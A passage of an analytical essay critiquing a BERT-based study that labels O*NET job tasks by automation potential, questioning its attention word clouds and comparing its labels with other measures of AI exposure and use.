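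Bayes' rule shows how much a reader's approval is worth as evidence. Let $R$ mean that the model relied on the words shown, and $C$ that the reader finds the cloud convincing:

$$\frac{P(R\mid C)}{P(\neg R\mid C)}=\frac{P(C\mid R)}{P(C\mid\neg R)}\times\frac{P(R)}{P(\neg R)}$$

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a model relied on the words in its word cloud. Suppose also that people find such clouds convincing 90 percent of the time when the model relied on those words and 85 percent of the time when it didn't. Finding the cloud convincing should then raise the reader's estimate only to 51 percent. If people found clouds convincing only 20 percent of the time when the model relied on something else, the estimate should rise to 82 percent.

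Nobody knows the real percentages for job tasks. Workers in Zhong and colleagues' study accepted most highlights from both versions of the model, which suggests that people are easily convinced when a prediction is correct and the highlighted words relate to it.

### A blinded test with three sets of clouds

An experiment could measure how much the trained model contributes to the clouds' appeal. Researchers would train one BERT classifier on the experts' labels and a second on the same statements with the labels shuffled, so that it could learn nothing useful about automation. They would then take task statements that neither model had seen, sort them by the experts' labels and draw three sets of clouds. One set would use the first model's attention, another would use the second model's, and the third would use only word counts from the raw text. All three would have the same filters, layout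 and number of words.

Sorting the statements by the experts' labels is important because sorting them by each model's own predictions would mix truck loading with childcare under every label for the shuffled model. Readers could then reject that model's clouds because of the mixed-up tasks, and the researchers would learn little about attention.

Each reader would see one set of clouds and rate, from 1 to 7, how strongly it suggests that the model labels tasks for sensible reasons. Neither the readers nor the people running the test would know where the clouds came from. Before seeing the clouds, readers would rate how easy some of the tasks are to automate, to show whether people who agree with the labels are easier to convince. Some readers could see the clouds under the wrong labels, to check that they are judging the content.

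If all three sets got similar ratings, the clouds' appeal would come from the text and the sorting, not from anything the model had learned. With 100 readers per set and a typical spread of 1.5 points in their ratings, the test could reliably detect differences of about 0.6 points. Researchers should repeat the test with several training runs, because one pair of models might differ by chance.

A stricter version would follow *Graphical Inference for Infovis* (Wickham, Cook and colleagues, 2010), which describes a test based on the police line-up. A chart of the real data is hidden among 19 decoys, and someone who hasn't seen it picks the one that looks different. Someone guessing at random has a 1 in 20 chance of being right. The paper demonstrates the method with several charts, including a word cloud of Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. For job tasks, the decoys would be clouds from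 19 models, each trained on a different shuffle of the labels. If five independent readers were guessing, two or more would pick the real cloud only about 2 percent of the time.

Picking the real cloud would show that training on real labels changes the attention weights in a way people can see. Finding out whether the model relied on the large words would still require tests that change the text. If nobody picked the real cloud, the difference might be too small to notice.

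### Using clouds to explore and communicate

Defenders of word clouds argue that much of the criticism judges them by a purpose they weren't designed for. Jonathan Feinberg, who created Wordle, writes in a chapter on the tool that it "was designed for pleasure". Viégas, Wattenberg and Feinberg (2009), in *Participatory Visualization with Wordle*, conclude from their survey of users that the clouds had become a medium of expression. According to Hearst and colleagues, most of those users made clouds from text they had written themselves or knew well. They could recognise a misleading word, which a reader unfamiliar with the 13,199 task statements can't do.

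Word clouds can also be useful in research. Hicke and colleagues found that 37 percent of the documents they surveyed used clouds for exploration, and 50 percent used them to summarise data for readers. Exploration is sound when researchers treat a surprising word as a reason to read the sentences it came from.

A word cloud is a sound way to communicate a modest claim that has other support. Xu and colleagues could have used theirs to introduce the kinds of tasks under each label, with a note explaining what word size means. Grouping the words by theme would have helped, and a list with bars would have made the values easier to compare. But they present the clouds as support for the model's predictions, which is closer to what Hicke and colleagues call hypothesis testing. A cloud can test a hypothesis only if it looks different when the hypothesis is false, which the blinded test would check.

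## Whether the labels match other measures of automation

The labels could still be wrong even if readers picked out the real word cloud every time and an erasure test confirmed that the model relied on the cloud's largest words. Whether a machine can load a truck depends on trucks, robots and costs, so no experiment on a text classifier can determine it. Checking the labels requires evidence about work from a source other than the five experts.

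Plenty of such evidence now exists, but it measures different things. A task is exposed to AI if AI could affect how people do it, whether by replacing the worker or by helping. Use means that people are applying AI to the task. The label Substitution means that full automation is possible, so a machine could do the task with nobody involved. Grading essays, for example, could be highly exposed, and teachers could use chatbots for it every week but still check every mark. High exposure therefore doesn't refute a label of Complementarity. Low use doesn't refute Substitution either, because people may not yet use AI for a task that it could fully automate.

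### The circle from theory to cloud

The match Xu and colleagues found between the word clouds and the bottlenecks is circular, because the experts based their votes on those bottlenecks and on theories of routine work, and BERT learned to copy their votes.

If the experts had instead believed a bad theory, for example that machines will soon take over all outdoor work, they would have voted Substitution for picking fruit and repairing roofs. BERT would have learned these labels just as easily, and the word cloud would have shown "crops" and "roofs". The cloud would have matched the theory just as well, so nothing in the procedure could have revealed the mistake.

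The match shows that the experts' votes were regular enough for a program to learn, and that the program can extend their scheme to statements they never saw. This is useful to anyone who trusts the experts, because nobody has to label more than 14,000 further O*NET statements by hand.

The model is also an imperfect copy of the experts. They gave the label Negligibility to 18.7 percent of a random sample of 5,060 O*NET statements, but the model gave it to only 11.2 percent of all 19,530. That is 2,188 statements, compared with about 3,650 at the experts' rate. Sampling error is only about one percentage point, too small to explain the gap. The model therefore makes work look more open to automation than the experts thought it was, and a word cloud can't show this.

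### What economists mean by a routine task

The usual definition of a routine task comes from the economists Autor, Levy and Murnane, whose 2003 paper started this line of research. As Mihaylov and Tijdens (2019) summarise it in *Measuring the Routine and Non-Routine Task Content...*, programmed rules can describe how to do a routine task, while a non-routine task takes skills that such rules can't describe. The definition concerns how a task is done, so a single word rarely shows whether the task is routine.

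Mihaylov and Tijdens hand-coded all 3,264 tasks that an international classification lists for 427 occupations. They decided against coding by keywords because the same verb repeatedly appeared in tasks from different categories.

| Verb | What the worker does | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Examining | Checks machine parts for breakage and wear | Non-routine manual |
| Examining | Checks patients' eyes | Non-routine analytic |
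| Examining | Checks logs to choose the best cuts, which laser scanners can also do | Routine manual |
| Sorting | Sorts mail | Routine manual |
| Sorting | Sorts tools and supplies for mine workers | Non-routine manual |
| Maintaining | Keeps discipline in a classroom | Non-routine interactive |
| Maintaining | Keeps up a library's journal subscriptions | Routine cognitive |

A frequency cloud would count all three kinds of examining together. Word pairs such as "data record" are more informative because they include the object, but a reader who saw "examining logs" would still need the detail about laser scanners.

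Whether a task counts as routine also depends on the date. Mihaylov and Tijdens asked whether the technology of the time could replace a worker. They classified driving as non-routine because people still did it, although they expected self-driving cars in the near future. In their scheme, machines can do routine tasks by definition. The theory behind the running case makes a real prediction only if experts can recognise a routine task without asking whether a machine can do it, and Xu and colleagues don't explain how their experts recognised one.

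### Coding tasks by hand and with language models

Mihaylov and Tijdens acknowledge three types of mistake they might make. They might put a routine task in the wrong routine category, put a non-routine task in the wrong non-routine category, or confuse routine with non-routine. Only the last type would change an estimate of how much work machines can do. They think it is the least common, but their examples show how hard it can be to tell routine tasks from non-routine ones. They count selling as non-routine because it takes persuasion, yet vending machines, online shops and self-service checkouts all sell things. They count harvesting as non-routine because a picker has to judge which fruit is ready, while an earlier German study classed it as routine manual work.

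About 13 percent of the 3,264 tasks have no single right label because they combine activities of different kinds, such as designing, installing and repairing lifts. Mihaylov and Tijdens gave those tasks two categories, but the running case allows only one label per statement. The complementarity label could cover a mixed task, but it also has to cover a simple task that a person and a machine do together.

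Researchers now often use a language model for this work. In the later project in the thesis, Xu prompted GPT-4o to judge whether a job task matched an AI task, such as machine translation, fully, partly or not at all. Its answers matched the annotators' reconciled answers on 86 percent of 300 pairs, with a kappa of 0.84, which is close to the agreement among the annotators themselves. Xu calls these pairs held out, but also says the worked examples in the prompt came from 300 annotated pairs, and doesn't make clear whether the two sets differ. If they overlap, the 86 percent is too high. Either way, it measures agreement about what two descriptions mean, which is easier to judge than whether a machine can do the job.

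Somerstep, Guha and colleagues (2026), in *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability*, used language models to match 789,768 work-related ChatGPT conversations from a public collection to O*NET tasks. One model summarised each request, a second found the three tasks closest in meaning, and a third removed tasks that didn't involve the same core skill. To check the second model, they compared its distances between tasks with distances in O*NET's own hierarchy. The correlation was 0.25, higher than the 0.20 for the model Anthropic had used for a similar index, but still low enough that many conversations could have been matched to the wrong task.

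### One occupation in four

Most tasks are Substitution tasks in 244 of 974 occupations (25.1 percent), and Xu and colleagues describe these occupations as at substantial risk of automation. They describe another 603 as at high risk of "complementarities" and 128 as comparatively safe.

The three counts add up to 975, one too many. A bigger problem is that the meaning of "safe" is unclear. The 128 safe occupations are probably those in which no label has a majority. In that case, a job with 45 percent Substitution and 45 percent Complementarity would count as safe. "Safe" is very unlikely to mean that most of a job's tasks are labeled Negligibility, because the tenth-highest share of that label is only 53 percent, and more than a hundred occupations would need shares between 50 and 53 percent.

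Xu and colleagues defend the 25.1 percent by pointing out that it lies between two well-known estimates, Frey and Osborne's 47 percent and Arntz and colleagues' 9 percent. This is weak support, because any count from 88 to 457 occupations would also lie between them. Mihaylov and Tijdens found that 16 percent of their occupations consisted of at least 70 percent routine tasks. That figure is also within the range, although it would mean about a third fewer occupations at risk.

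The three numbers also measure different things. The 47 and the 9 are shares of employment, although Xu and colleagues twice describe the 47 as a share of occupations. Their own figure counts every occupation equally, regardless of how many people work in it. This can matter a good deal, since the 16 percent of occupations in Mihaylov and Tijdens's study held roughly 11 percent of Dutch workers. The rules for calling an occupation automatable differ too. According to Mihaylov and Tijdens, Frey and Osborne's experts marked an occupation as automatable only if they thought machines could do all of its tasks, and an algorithm then extended those judgements to other occupations. In the running case, slightly more than half of an occupation's tasks is enough.

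Xu and colleagues also cite an earlier study of their own, a chapter in the thesis, which found 25.3 percent of occupations at risk. That model learned from 112 occupations, with labels taken partly from Frey and Osborne's experts, so its result isn't independent of their 47 percent estimate. The highest risk it gave any occupation was 0.7002, for file clerks, and the second highest was 0.6968. Xu set the cut-off at 0.69, which put 230 of 910 occupations at risk. At 0.70, the threshold that Mihaylov and Tijdens take from Frey and Osborne, only file clerks would have counted as at risk.

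The two studies differ on which occupations are at risk. Real estate brokers are listed second on the earlier list, but the BERT study places them among the ten least automatable occupations, with 58 percent of their tasks labelled Negligibility. Lists of the same length can contain different occupations, so the near-identical percentages are little evidence that either list is right.

For the last external check, Xu and colleagues compared their industry results with four sectors that the consultancy McKinsey had identified as susceptible to automation. Three of the four (accommodation and food, manufacturing, and retail) are among the five most vulnerable in their results. The fourth, transport and warehousing, is not. Five sectors picked at random from the 20 would include at least three of the four only about 3 percent of the time, so the overlap is probably not luck. But one of the two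 sources they cite for the bottlenecks is an article by McKinsey authors, so the agreement may just mean that both groups reasoned from similar ideas about which work is hard for machines.

### Labels that the clouds don't explain

Some results for single occupations are surprising. Sales agents in financial services have 75 percent of their tasks labelled Negligibility, a higher share than clergy or choreographers. None of the cloud terms that Xu and colleagues list mentions selling, clients or finance. The label has some support in theory, since Mihaylov and Tijdens also treat selling as non-routine. But the clouds can't show whether BERT responded to signs of persuasion, banking vocabulary or something else.

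The 75 percent may also rest on very few task statements. The other shares are 13 and 12 percent, which would fit an occupation with eight statements, six under one label and one under each of the others. Changing a single label could then move the 75 percent share by 12.5 points. If the model mislabels roughly one statement in five, one or two of the eight labels are probably wrong.

The labels for medical work are just as puzzling. "Medical procedures" is one of the human-centred cloud terms, and 63 percent of respiratory therapists' tasks are labelled Negligibility. But none of medical assistants' tasks have that label, and 85 percent are labelled Substitution. Mihaylov and Tijdens coded medical assistants' work quite differently, with cleaning examination rooms as a non-routine manual task and giving injections as a non-routine analytic one.

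Mihaylov and Tijdens also disagree with BERT's labels for manual jobs. In the running case, pile-driver operators have 100 percent Substitution, and maids and housekeeping cleaners have 87 percent. Mihaylov and Tijdens classify both kinds of work as non-routine, because driving mobile machinery and cleaning rooms require workers to adapt to their surroundings. This doesn't prove BERT wrong, since they were judging what machines could do in 2019, while Xu and colleagues were forecasting the following decade. But the forecast relies on progress in robotics, which is missing from the word-cloud explanation that such tasks are "routine and predictable".

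### What AI can do and what people use it for

The most direct recent evidence comes from workers' ratings of AI output. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) gave 41 language models examples of more than 6,000 O*NET tasks and collected over 60,000 ratings from people with experience of the work. The nine-point scale resembles the three labels in the running case. Scores from 1 to 3 mean the output is not useful, 4 to 6 that a person would have to edit it, and 7 to 9 that a manager would accept it as it is.

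Overall, 60 percent of the responses scored 7 or more. The rate was 63.9 percent for office and administrative work, 62.6 percent for sales, 61.5 percent for community and social services, and 61.0 percent for education. Legal work had the lowest rate, at 49.8 percent. Someone reading the word clouds would expect a much wider gap between office work and education.

These figures don't show that the labels are wrong. Mertens and colleagues used only tasks that involve substantial text, so for transport workers they tested paperwork but not loading. Every example had to include all the necessary information, and none required the model to deal with a client over several meetings. A sales agent's proposal might be good enough to send even if the client still wants to talk to a person. A 60 percent success rate is also well short of full automation, because someone has to find the 40 percent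 of outputs that fail.

The results cast doubt on fixed labels. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the best models' success rate on tasks that take a person an hour and a half rose from about 60 to 70 percent. Mertens and colleagues found similar gains across most kinds of work. Xu and colleagues presented their labels in 2023, so the label Negligibility may no longer fit some tasks that it fit then.

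Records of AI use also differ from the other measures. In the conversations that Somerstep and colleagues analysed, people used ChatGPT disproportionately for the arts, business, finance, programming and mathematics. Only 0.4 percent of occupations showed AI use for at least three quarters of their tasks. In Anthropic's index, which draws on its own users' conversations, the figure had been about 4 percent. The two estimates of the same share differ tenfold, though they cover different users and apply different thresholds for counting a task.

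Few people use a chatbot for washing dishes or driving piles, so the occupations with the most Substitution would hardly appear in these records even if machines did all of the work. The gap between the 0.4 percent and the 25.1 percent therefore doesn't show that the forecast was badly wrong. People also ask for help with tasks that AI does badly. Somerstep and colleagues tested an AI agent (a model that can operate other software) on nine occupations that often appear in their index, and it got about 60 percent of the required software commands right.

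Tools built for such agents also suggest where AI may soon do more than give advice. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) covers 177,436 of these tools, published between November 2024 and February 2026. Software development accounts for 67 percent of the tools and 90 percent of the downloads. Tools that let an agent change something, for instance by editing a file, sending an email or executing a financial trade, grew from 27 to 65 percent of use over the period.

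A tool that places trades shows that software can do part of what financial firms do, but not that the sales agents' labels are wrong, because executing a trade is a different task from persuading someone to invest. Stein measured use by downloads, which don't show whether an agent ever ran the tool or whether it replaced anyone.

### Education, both sheltered and exposed

Xu's own thesis contains the sharpest contrast with the word clouds. "Educational program" is one of the human-centred terms, and educational services are among the least vulnerable industries in the BERT study. But in a later chapter, Xu builds an index of exposure to AI in which education has the highest average of all the major occupational groups.

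The index links each job task to AI tasks through GPT-4o's judgements. Each AI task $a$ has a score, $\text{GPS}_a$, which combines how fast its benchmark results improved with how many papers researchers published on it. The exposure of job task $j$ is a weighted average:

$$\text{Exposure}_j=\frac{\sum_a w_{ja}\,\text{GPS}_a}{\sum_a w_{ja}}$$

The weight $w_{ja}$ is 1 for a full match and 0.5 for a partial one. Suppose a teaching task fully matches text generation, which scores 0.76, and partly matches dialogue systems, which score 0.32. Its exposure is (0.76 + 0.16) / 1.5, or 0.61. Without the partial match, it would be 0.76, so counting this second way AI could help makes the task look less exposed.

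The index measures the pace of progress in AI research, so an ability that AI had already mastered would score low. Its benchmark data end in 2022. To score an occupation, Xu weights each task's exposure by how central the task is to the job and sums the results instead of averaging them, so occupations with more matching statements tend to score higher. Marketing managers and actuaries score 0.00, which is hard to believe for jobs that involve so much writing and calculation.

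The result for education has a further weakness. The 37 occupations for college teachers share many task statements. For example, 34 of these occupations include keeping attendance and grade records. A single judgement by GPT-4o can therefore raise or lower the exposure of nearly all of them. The median exposure is 0.63 for teaching tasks and 0.40 for the rest, but among statements that matched at least one AI task, the average exposure was only 0.04 higher for teaching tasks.

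Xu also compares how education jobs rank under several measures. The table seems to list quarters of occupations from most to least exposed. If so, 62.5 percent of education jobs are in the top quarter of the exposure index, but only 4 percent are in the top quarter of the BERT measure. Other evidence on education falls in between or measures something else.

| Source | What it measures | Finding for education |
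|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Potential for automation | Among the five least vulnerable industries |
| Xu, later chapter | Exposure, by research momentum up to 2022 | Highest average of the major occupational groups |
| Mertens and colleagues | Whether AI's text is usable without edits | 61.0 percent, against 60.0 percent for all work |
| Somerstep and colleagues | Use in public conversations | Less use than in Anthropic's index |
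| Stein | Tools available to AI agents | One popular toolset grades students in bulk and uploads course materials |

All of these can be true. AI can draft a reading list or mark a quiz while a school still needs teachers, and Complementarity would be the right label for much of that work. Xu and colleagues pooled their terms for Complementarity and Negligibility, so readers can't tell which forecast "educational program" belonged to. The exposure index hardly conflicts with a forecast of Complementarity and conflicts more seriously with one of Negligibility. Even then it wouldn't refute the forecast, because exposure includes AI helping workers as well as replacing them.

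"Trucks load", from the Substitution cloud, has the opposite problem. Xu simulated a leap in robotics by raising the scores of four AI tasks, including robotic grasping from 0.38 to 0.80. The AI exposure of loading and unloading trucks rose by 0.41. Because the scale ends at 1, it must have started at 0.59 or lower, which is below the median for teaching tasks. The label may still be right, because conveyors and forklifts can automate loading without AI, and the experts were asked about automation of every kind.
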